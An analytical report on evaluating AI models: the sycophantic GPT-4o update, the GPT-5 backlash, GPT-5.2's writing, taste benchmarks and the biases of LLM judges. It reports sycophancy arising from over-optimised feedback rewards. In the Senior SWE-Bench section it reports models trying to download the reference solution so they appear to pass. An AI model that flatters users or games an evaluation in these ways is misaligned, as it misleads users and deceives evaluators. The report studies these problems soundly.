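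Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model proved too easy to over-optimise, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. People usually click thumbs-down when something has gone wrong, but a thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was flattering. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a personal stake in hearing that it is brilliant. A stranger rating the same answer has no such stake but may know less about what the person asking needed.

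These explanations are plausible but untested in public. OpenAI's review gives neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the clicks. It is also unclear how bad the update was overall. Lambert says the updated model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate.

### What OpenAI changed about testing

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and let some users opt in to an early "alpha" version. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.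 It promised to announce even small updates in future and to list their known limitations.

A sycophancy test can catch only a fault that someone has already thought of. Giving more weight to hands-on testing matters more for the next unexpected fault, but testers will also dislike some good updates. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A company that cancelled all 26 would lose more than two good updates for each bad one it stopped. It would do better to delay those updates and investigate, for example by asking testers what felt wrong and writing a test for it.

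### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that, with web search, its answers to typical ChatGPT requests were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

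On the same day, OpenAI began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, without a transition period. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user called this a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user could select it again (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

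Users who protested complained about the quality of GPT-5's answers, faulty routing, the loss of a familiar companion and the lack of choice. Only the first complaint directly concerns whether people prefer a higher-scoring model's answers.

### Were GPT-5's answers worse?

Blind comparisons are the best evidence on quality. Surge AI paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations with both models on personal topics, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. Participants preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie. Surge describes this as a clear preference, but if the conversations were independent, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so chance could explain it.

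The evaluators reported some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations and 2% of GPT-5's. They found more than half of both models' responses robotic, GPT-5's more often. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o had responded to the vulnerability in a message, while GPT-5 had given useful advice without addressing it. Another preferred GPT-5 because GPT-4o offered only reassurance about a lack of dating success.

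An anonymous developer's website let the public try a similar comparison. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting so that users could not easily recognise them. These instructions may have removed some of what people liked about GPT-4o. The results also came only from people who chose to share them.

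Neither comparison supports the claim that GPT-5's ordinary answers were much worse. But people did not clearly prefer its answers on personal topics, despite its large gains on programming and mathematics tests.

*SEAL Showdown*, run by Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, asks people to choose between answers during their ordinary chats. Their votes show a sharper divergence between versions of GPT-5. GPT-5 Chat, which ChatGPT used for quick replies, shared first place after an adjustment for style. The reasoning version came 14th of 22 entries at low effort, 19th at medium effort and 21st at high effort, although more effort usually raises its score on other benchmarks.

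Scale's adjustment for style did not change the order of the three effort levels, and programming requests did not clearly improve the reasoning version's position. When Scale asked paid annotators to write prompts for comparing models, GPT-5 still lost most of its decided comparisons with 11 of 12 rivals. However, OpenAI had designed the reasoning version mainly for developers' programming and agent tasks, which short chats represent poorly. The votes are good evidence that extra reasoning made the model less appealing in conversation, but weak evidence about its value for long technical work.

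### Routing, attachment and lost choice

A faulty router probably made GPT-5 look worse than it was at launch. The router sent each ChatGPT request to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the router had broken down for part of the first day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

Even when the router worked, people could get a weaker model than the launch scores suggested. OpenAI had measured those scores at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis at high effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort (Willison, 2025). As with Llama 4 Maverick, many people were not using the version that had earned the headline score.

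Other users missed GPT-4o itself. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the days after GPT-5's launch. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. Some users wrote about losing a friend. Another ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" and had received no warning of its removal.

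Many users also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure was 51.6% among posts that called the change "forced" or something similar, though there were only 31 of them. Users who objected on these grounds might have protested even if GPT-5 had written better answers to every request.

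The dispute continued after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they also covered changes to GPT-4o while it was still available. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

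The complaints about warmth are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. Someone who missed constant praise may have been complaining about a real improvement. But a person can want warmth, such as sympathy after a bad day, without wanting the chatbot to agree with everything they say. Surge's evaluators found sycophancy in only a small share of GPT-4o's conversations, so it is unlikely to account for all of that model's appeal.

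Altman told reporters that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout" and that OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade, according to Platformer. The company promised a warmer model and said that feedback about GPT-4o's conversational style had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. This figure probably understates how many would have preferred the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it instead of the default, and many others may never have compared the two.

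### GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and presented it as its most capable series for professional work. The table lists some results from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

| Test | GPT-5.1 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 50.8 | 55.6 |
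| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 17.6 | 52.9 |
| ChatGPT answers without errors, no web search | 87.3 | 88.0 |

OpenAI ran both models at their maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2 had a higher maximum. None of these tests measures whether prose is pleasant to read. In its announcement, OpenAI gave far more space to spreadsheets, presentations and code than to writing, though it promised that the model was "still enjoyable to talk to". The experts in the GDPval comparisons also judged GPT-5.2's work favourably, but they were mostly judging business documents with detailed specifications.

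At a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, someone told OpenAI's Sam Altman that people found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

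The multitask model predicts this effect, and the explanation comes from someone who knew how the company had divided its effort. That makes it stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but it doesn't show how much worse the prose was. The comparison was also with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had promoted for natural conversation and help with writing. In August 2025, OpenAI limited GPT-4.5 to its most expensive individual plan because the model was so costly to run. GPT-4.5 may have written better partly because it was a different and more expensive kind of model. To isolate the effect of neglect, a researcher would need readers to compare responses from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 to the same requests, without knowing which model wrote which.

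Individual reviews describe specific faults but cannot establish how common they were. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found that GPT-5.2 had a flatter tone, translated worse, and lost track of details in contracts and untidy notes. The last complaint contrasts with the launch results, which included large gains on tests of long documents. Gupta's explanation was that real documents are messier than the ones in benchmarks.

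OpenAI tried to improve its models' writing. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update to the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses on 10 February 2026. A later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which the notes describe as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". The notes are good evidence that OpenAI took the complaints seriously. It remains unclear whether the changes worked, because the notes give only the company's own view and there seems to be no published blind comparison of these models' prose with GPT-4.5's.

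### How much complaints can show

The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people dislike a model. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 was released. If one in 10,000 had posted a single complaint, there would have been 70,000 posts, more than Wu collected in eight months. A few people can also write many of the complaints. The 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, all of them using a slogan that called for GPT-4o to stay.

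Angry reactions also attract more attention than quiet approval, so a list of controversial releases makes the problem look more common than it is. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) partly address this in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* by also examining releases that people liked. They collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025, used a language model to classify posts about AI models as positive, negative or neutral, and compared equal periods before and after each release. The table shows the change in each category's share of posts, in percentage points.

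| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. GPT-5.1 partly reversed the reaction, more because people stopped complaining about the removal of GPT-4o than because they were enthusiastic about the new model. A backlash on the scale of GPT-5's was unusual, since the average change in sentiment across all the company's releases was slightly favourable, with positive posts up 0.9 points and negative ones down 0.5. Complaints were still common over the whole period, with 38% of posts negative and 20% positive.

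The sentiment figures reflect more than the quality of answers. DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception in the table, largely because heavy demand caused errors and downtime, and many of those affected admired the model itself. Claude 4 had the best reception, but its release coincided with the general availability of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool appeared in 64 of 100 sampled posts on the topics that grew most after the release, and in 13 of 100 on the fading topics before it. People may have been praising the tool as much as the model. Reddit users are also more technical than most people, and the comparison periods were long enough to hide brief reactions.

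Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also drew complaints. Lambert reported in May 2025 that many programmers still considered it worse than the preceding version of Claude 3.5 because it hallucinated and behaved oddly, though its faults were less serious than those of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Conversely, GPT-4o's benchmark scores were modest by August 2025, and it solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. But Surge's evaluators, who did not know which model had written each answer, liked its answers on personal topics at least about as much as GPT-5's.

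## Measuring taste in finished work

The complaints about GPT-5.2's prose are hard to settle because the quality of prose is hard to measure. Prose, posters, book covers and programming style have no answer key, so the standard must come from people, who disagree. An evaluator also has to decide which ability to test, since a model may recognise the better of two pieces of work without being able to produce it. Judging finished work is a separate problem from research taste, which means choosing which idea to pursue before anyone can see the result.

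### Expert agreement as a ceiling

Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs of posters and gets a point each time it picks the one that a particular expert preferred. All experts would make the same choice on 60 pairs, and they are evenly divided on the other 40. Two experts will then agree on the 60 clear pairs and, by chance, on about half of the rest, for a total of about 80. The best possible model will also score about 80, because knowing more about posters wouldn't help it predict one expert's choice on a divided pair. A score of 78 would therefore be close to the best possible, while 95 would suggest that the answers had leaked.

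For this reason evaluators often treat the rate at which experts agree as a ceiling on accuracy. The true ceiling is higher, though, if experts disagree because they sometimes slip and not because their tastes differ. Suppose every pair has a favourite, and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

while a model that always picks the favourite matches one expert with probability *p*. In the GDPval comparisons of professional work, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to a *p* of about 0.82, so a model could score 82%. If the answer key were the majority vote of three such experts, the ceiling would rise to about 92%. A bigger panel cancels out slips, but it can't settle a pair on which expert opinion is truly split.

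The ceiling on agreement also depends on the question. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled 100 samples and agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. They agreed much more about whether a story was complete and followed its prompt than about its genre, tone and style. An LLM judge matched their combined labels 89.9% of the time. On genre, tone and style, it agreed with the combined labels slightly more than people agreed with each other, which is possible because a combined label varies less than one person's.

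Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human raters on 20 sets of judgements. For many of the sets, they estimated an upper bound from how well one rater agreed with the whole group. GPT-4o exceeded this bound on ratings of recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.65 for a single person. On one set of yes-or-no judgements about conversations, its agreement with people was close to zero, far below what a single person achieved. The models tested are now old, but the comparison with human agreement is still useful, because a figure such as "80% agreement" means little without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same task.

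### Consensual assessment

Psychologists have faced the same problem in measuring creativity. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which defines a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. In a typical study, schoolchildren write a story about the same drawing, and experts rate the stories for creativity without conferring.

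The experts get no rubric. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, explains that they need not know why one piece is more creative than another, as long as they agree that it is. The method suits qualities that experts recognise more easily than they can define. OpenAI's hands-on testers rely on similar judgement when they report that a model feels slightly off.

Averaging several experts makes the result steadier. If the ratings of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* experts is

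*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When experts' ratings correlate at only 0.4, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. A researcher can therefore rank stories dependably with enough experts, even if they often disagree with each other.

The Encyclopedia of Creativity defines reliability in this technique as agreement among raters. Agreement does not guarantee construct validity, because experts who trained at the same schools may share the same tastes and agree in disliking something that their successors will admire. Cseh and Jeffries note in *A scattered CAT*, a critical review, that the technique is reputed to be a gold standard. Under Amabile's definition, which requires expert judges, an Arena-style vote by people who don't know the field measures popularity rather than creativity, however many of them take part.

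### Picking the better design

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TasteBench, which tests whether a model recognises good work. The benchmark contains 250 pairs of items, such as posters, logos, book covers and diagrams of software. The model must pick the item in each pair that is better crafted, more coherent and better suited to its brief. Three human experts judged every pair. The researchers did not use clicks or likes to determine the correct answers, because people also click on things that are merely provocative.

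A pair counted only if at least 60% of its experts agreed, which meant two of the three. If each expert had to choose one of two items, every pair would meet that threshold, and none of the 250 pairs was excluded. The experts were unanimous on 247 of them. This agreement puts the ceiling near 100%, but mainly because the choices were easy.

Wu and colleagues then checked how well a program could do without looking at the work. One that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%, because the better item came first in that share of pairs. One that looked for a telltale word in the file names would have scored 91.2%. The researchers wrote a tool to shuffle the order, and on a harder subset of 107 pairs it cut the share with the better item first from 91.6% to 49.5%. They recommend shuffling every pair when the benchmark is built and removing revealing words from file names.

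TasteBench tested five models using a shuffled order, so position cannot explain the scores. All five got every book, brand and technology pair right. On the 80 visual pairs, they got between 67 and 73 right, a spread that chance could easily produce. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, got 72, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra with 70 and Claude Sonnet 5 with 69. TasteBench therefore can't yet rank models by taste.

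Wu and colleagues advise treating any subject on which every model scores perfectly as unmeasured rather than solved, and they plan a second round with harder pairs. They have not yet tested whether models can judge work by the standards of a particular period or subculture, or whether a model trained to predict clicks would do badly. They also acknowledge that an agreement threshold may discard interesting disputes. Any benchmark of taste faces this trade-off, because pairs on which experts agree give a clean answer key, but contested pairs may be where a model with good taste would stand out.

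### Generated designs beside award winners

*DesignTaste* instead tests the designs that models produce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote briefs from award-winning designs, giving each design's subject and purpose but leaving its appearance open. One brief is for a poster that announces a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal, makes it feel like a collective event and mentions that swimmers need a ticket. Six image generators produced designs from 403 such briefs, 100 for posters and 303 for packaging, books, advertising and other design work.

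A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored each image separately on five dimensions, with no information about who had made it or whether it had won an award. The table gives the poster scores out of 100. ArtArk scored highest among the generators.

| Dimension | Weight | Award winners | ArtArk | Other five generators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thematic expression | 20% | 80.4 | 82.7 | 77.9–80.9 |
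| Creative originality | 30% | 77.2 | 71.4 | 61.5–65.4 |
| Visual organisation | 15% | 70.1 | 82.9 | 75.9–82.1 |
| Aesthetic expression | 20% | 82.3 | 83.2 | 78.5–80.8 |
| Formal completion | 15% | 80.4 | 84.0 | 74.9–81.6 |
| Overall | | 78.3 | 79.6 | 72.4–75.8 |

Every generator scored below the award winners on originality, both for posters and for the other designs. But on posters, every generator scored above the winners on visual organisation, which covers composition, hierarchy and spacing.

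ArtArk's overall lead depends on the weights. Averaged over the other four dimensions, it leads the award-winning posters by 4.4 points, and on originality it trails by 5.8. If originality has weight *w*, the overall lead is

4.4(1 − *w*) − 5.8*w*,

which reaches zero when *w* is about 0.43. Someone who thinks originality is half of what makes a poster good would prefer the award winners. On the other designs, the lead disappears once originality counts for more than about 36%.

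A bigger doubt is whether the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is reliable. It gave the award-winning poster for the swimming parade 67 and ArtArk's version 82.5, although a design competition had named the award winner one of the year's hundred best posters. The jury never saw ArtArk's version, which may really be better. But the judge may also have scored a deliberately unruly layout as a poor one, even though its instructions allowed for unconventional work. Chen and colleagues did not have designers rate the images, but name this as a next step. The comparison was also slightly unfair to some professionals, because the judge received only the first image from each award page, which might show just a detail of the work.

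The benchmark's code is in a repository under the name ArtArk-AI, which is also the name of the winning model. The ranking would be much more convincing if people with no connection to ArtArk repeated the test with designers as judges. The low originality scores are easier to believe because all six generators received them.

### Code that works and code worth keeping

Programs are a useful middle case because tests can check only part of their quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is an attempt to automate maintainers' judgement as well as the tests. Its 100 tasks, half of them private, come from 12 open-source projects and are based mostly on work by programmers who know those projects well.

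The instructions in Senior SWE-Bench read like a short message from a colleague and leave most of the design to the model. This makes testing difficult, because tests that require particular names would reject good solutions, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified did. In one task, the model must make Harbor, a tool for running AI evaluations, handle jobs with several steps. The original programmers put the steps in a folder called "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well.

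In Snorkel AI's process, an expert writes general instructions for what to check, such as whether the steps run in order and their scores combine correctly. An AI agent then reads the submitted solution and writes tests that use that solution's names and layout. The tests run like any others, with no language model deciding the result. Snorkel AI tries the process three times on the expert's solution, which must always pass, and three times on the unchanged code, which must always fail.

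A solution that passes these checks and tests written in advance counts towards the basic solve rate. To count as tasteful, it must also satisfy a rubric for the task, avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare acceptably with the expert's version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each make this comparison by grading the code for minimality (roughly, changing no more than necessary), approach, hygiene (roughly, leaving no mess), fluency (roughly, reading naturally) and craftsmanship. The code passes the comparison if their average grade is above 2 out of 5, which Snorkel AI compares to getting better than a D.

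These are some results from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* in late November 2026. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

| Model | Basic solve rate (%) | Tasteful solve rate (%) | Share of basic solutions that were tasteful (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 36.8 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 56 |
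| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4 | 27.7 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 30.5 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2 | 14.7 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 16.8 | 41 |

More than a third of the top-ranked model's working solutions failed on quality. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved equally many tasks at the basic level, but Opus 4.8 produced about twice as many tasteful solutions, a difference that a buyer who saw only the basic rate would have missed. Across all 23 models on the leaderboard, however, the two rates correlate at about 0.89, partly because a tasteful solution must first work. With only 100 tasks, a gap of two or three points between models means little.

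The two judges' opinion of the code accounts for only part of the gap between the rates. If the four extra requirements were independent and a working solution met each one 89% of the time, it would meet all four about 63% of the time, close to the leader's figure. An ordinary weakness on each requirement could therefore produce the whole gap.

Scores from different months are hard to compare. In July, Snorkel AI reported tasteful solve rates of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 17.2% for Grok 4.5. By late November, the rates were 34.7% and 23.2%. The models are unlikely to have improved on their own, so the tasks, settings or scoring had probably changed.

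### Who sets the standard for code

Programmers objected to the benchmark soon after its release. In *Senior SWE-Bench*, a Hacker News thread that matt_d started, one anonymous commenter wrote that asking a language model for a subjective judgement "seems fundamentally flawed". Another argued that taste in code is just opinion, because customers pay for machines that work.

Taste in code is not entirely a matter of opinion. Snorkel AI gives the example of a programmer who writes a new login system for one part of a program instead of using the existing one. The new system may work, but somebody will have to maintain both. Other criteria, such as fluency, are more a matter of preference. The benchmark limits the role of personal preference by judging code against the project's own conventions. If a project leaves most functions undocumented, for example, the judges should not penalise a newcomer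 for doing the same.

The objection to the judges is more serious because Snorkel AI doesn't report how often they agreed with human reviewers. It says that it calibrated the judges against reviewers and set the threshold conservatively, but without an agreement rate, readers can't tell whether the tasteful solve rate reflects the standards of experienced programmers or those of two language models. The low threshold reduces this problem, because judges are more likely to recognize poor code correctly than to tell very good code from excellent code.

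Both judges also come from companies whose models lead the ranking, so they could favour their own companies' models. The results show little sign of blatant favouritism. GPT-5.4 was one of the judges, but only 41% of its own working solutions counted as tasteful, compared with an average of about 54% across the leaderboard. A milder bias could still affect close comparisons.

Another weakness of using an expert's solution as the reference is that a model might copy it. Snorkel AI found that some models try to obtain the original code, for instance by downloading a published package that contains it. A copied solution would match the reference perfectly and appear to show excellent taste.

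### Expert readers, ordinary readers and LLM judges

With prose, the choice of readers can reverse the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a study in which 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by AI. When the models worked from a prompt and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for preferring AI on writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference. The other readers favoured the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

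The general readers hardly agreed among themselves. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa and related statistics, of the form

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On writing quality, agreement (*κ*) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two trained readers agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. By the earlier formula, even a model that always picked the more popular excerpt would match a general reader only about 64% of the time. The general readers had a collective preference, but it is a weak guide to what any one of them will like.

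The experts' preference could also change. The same study and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which also used expert and lay judges, found that AI could match or surpass expert writers after fine-tuning (further training) on high-quality books. So the experts probably disliked the prompted prose because of how it read, rather than because a machine wrote it.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests why studies of AI fiction contradict one another. Some report that lay readers prefer AI writing even to Shakespeare's, while others report that experts consistently favour human writing. The researchers found two main types of reader, one of which, made up largely of lay readers, cared most about rich but accessible language. A study's result therefore depends on its mixture of readers, and an average over both types may not reflect the preferences of either.

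LLM judges can miss the same flaws that ordinary readers miss. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used a language model to score creative writing for novelty and for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression makes sense in context. The novelty scores helped predict the preferences of both experts and crowd workers, but the pragmaticality scores predicted only the crowd workers' preferences. This may be because the model and the crowd workers both accepted striking phrases that experts recognised as nonsense. Bavaresco and colleagues had also found that every model's graded ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts' ratings.

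A newer study of summaries suggests the opposite. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts, crowd workers and two LLM judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, neither the judges nor the crowd agreed with the experts at all.

These results are compatible, because whether a summary is consistent with its source is largely a factual matter, and a language model may check it more thoroughly than a hurried crowd worker. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found the same difference within one task. When an LLM judge assessed whether reviews of scientific literature covered the expected papers, its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.55. It did worse at judging whether the evidence supported the claims and how coherent the reviews were.

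Overall, the experts in that study ranked the human reviews first. The judge gave them 310 points on a chess-style rating scale and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2490. Taken literally, that gap means a human review would win about one in 280,000 comparisons. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that an LLM judge strongly favoured AI-written stories over human ones, contrary to the judgments of human readers. Neither the judge nor the readers knew who had written each story. An LLM judge may therefore be useful for comparing two models' summaries but a poor guide to whether a model writes as well as a person.

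### The biases of LLM judges

One bias behind such errors is a preference for familiar text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges recognise and favour their own writing, and that later work linked this to how familiar the text is, not only to which model wrote it. If so, hiding the model's name does not remove the bias, and neither does using a judge from another company whose models write similarly. In Bavaresco and colleagues' comparison, every model agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text.

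Judges are also influenced by the order in which they see two answers. Suppose a judge gives a story an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 65%, which removes the advantage of coming first. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) use this remedy in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. It doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't help when a judge always picks the first story, because every pair then averages 50%. DesignTaste avoids the problem by scoring each answer in a separate prompt.

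For length, Nik Khah and Bahreini make much the same adjustment as Arena's researchers made to votes. They fit a formula,

*P* = *a* + *b* × (difference in predictability) + *c* × (difference in length),

where *P* is the judge's probability of preferring one story to another. The *b* term then estimates the effect of predictability between stories of equal length. They measured predictability by how much probability another language model gave to each successive word or part of a word.

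Nik Khah and Bahreini applied this to two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. As training turned the models from text predictors into assistants, length and order swayed their judgements more. When asked which of two texts was more creative, the models trained as assistants no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Every model passed the same check when asked which text was better.

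This kind of check takes little effort and should come before any use of an LLM judge, since a judge that can't tell a story from a jumble of words can't be relied on to rank novelists. The models tested were small, and the leading ones would probably pass. But the result shows that a single word in the instructions can determine whether a judge works.

Another remedy is to use several judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did. A panel helps only if its judges make different mistakes. If they all score long, familiar prose too highly, averaging their scores won't correct the bias. Repeating the test with one judge is no substitute, because its scores can be highly consistent and still differ from people's. In another study cited there, two small judges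 gave very repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

Bavaresco and colleagues recommend comparing an LLM judge with experts on the specific task before any use of the judge, and no adjustment replaces this comparison. It should include the kinds of work the judge will later rank. A judge tested only on AI-written essays could pass easily and then rate every human essay last.

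### Recognising good work and producing it

Someone who can't cook may still know a good meal, and the same may be true of models. The two abilities are connected, however, because a model that recognises good work can write several drafts and keep the best. Suppose the quality of its drafts has a standard deviation of 10 points and its opinion of them has a correlation of *r* with their true quality. Picking the best of ten will improve the result by about

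15.4 × *r*

points on average. With a correlation of 0.8 the gain is 12 points, and with 0.3 it is less than 5. A model with no taste gains nothing from the extra drafts.

Nik Khah and Bahreini provide the most direct evidence on whether models' writing and judging change together. Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than those of the untrained version, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. But when the trained models judged which story was better, their preference for predictable writing barely increased. The estimated increase was less than one percentage point, and the data make an increase of more than about five points unlikely.

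So the training changed how these models wrote but had little effect on which writing they preferred. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model to improve its own prose, since the model may have kept its taste even though training made its writing duller. However, predictable prose is not always bad, and the evidence is limited to two small model families and ten story prompts.

Some evidence also suggests that models contain information about quality that their scores don't reflect. Gemma 3's and Qwen 3.5's scores for the fluency of summaries disagreed with the experts'. But when researchers trained simple programs to rate fluency from the models' internal activity, the programs agreed moderately well with the experts, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.60. Better prompts might make the models' scores reflect more of this information.

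Epoch AI's tests are less encouraging. The models produced substandard work and then preferred it to better work by people. If that is common, a model that reviews its own drafts will approve their faults.

A high score on TasteBench therefore doesn't yet predict a high score on a test like DesignTaste, or the reverse. The two tests had no models in common, and TasteBench was too easy to separate the models it included. A proper test would have the same models produce work and judge other people's, with experts grading the models' work and setting the standard for their judgements. If the models that judged best also produced the best work, evaluators could use the judging test, which is easier to run, to predict the quality of a model's own work.

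## Measuring judgement about what to do next

An evaluator can inspect a finished poster or program, but judgement about what to do next leaves no finished product to inspect. For example, a programmer may see two ways to fix a bug, or a scientist may have money for only one of two experiments. The evaluator needs an outside standard to mark the choice right or wrong.

### Three standards for a good choice

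An evaluator can look at what happened when someone carried the choice out. Persuasive wording cannot change an outcome, but luck and skill in execution can. Suppose the better of two approaches works 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. An evaluator tries each once and keeps only the cases in which one succeeded and the other failed. The better approach will be the successful one in

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%

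of those cases, so nearly a third of the answer key will be wrong.

Another standard is what a community later valued, such as the papers that other researchers cited or the ideas they took up. This standard draws on many people's opinions, but it can take years, may reflect fame or fashion, and misses good ideas that nobody tried.

Experts can judge an idea before anyone does the work, but they disagree, and they can all be wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts a case in which expert researchers rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

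### Choosing at a fork

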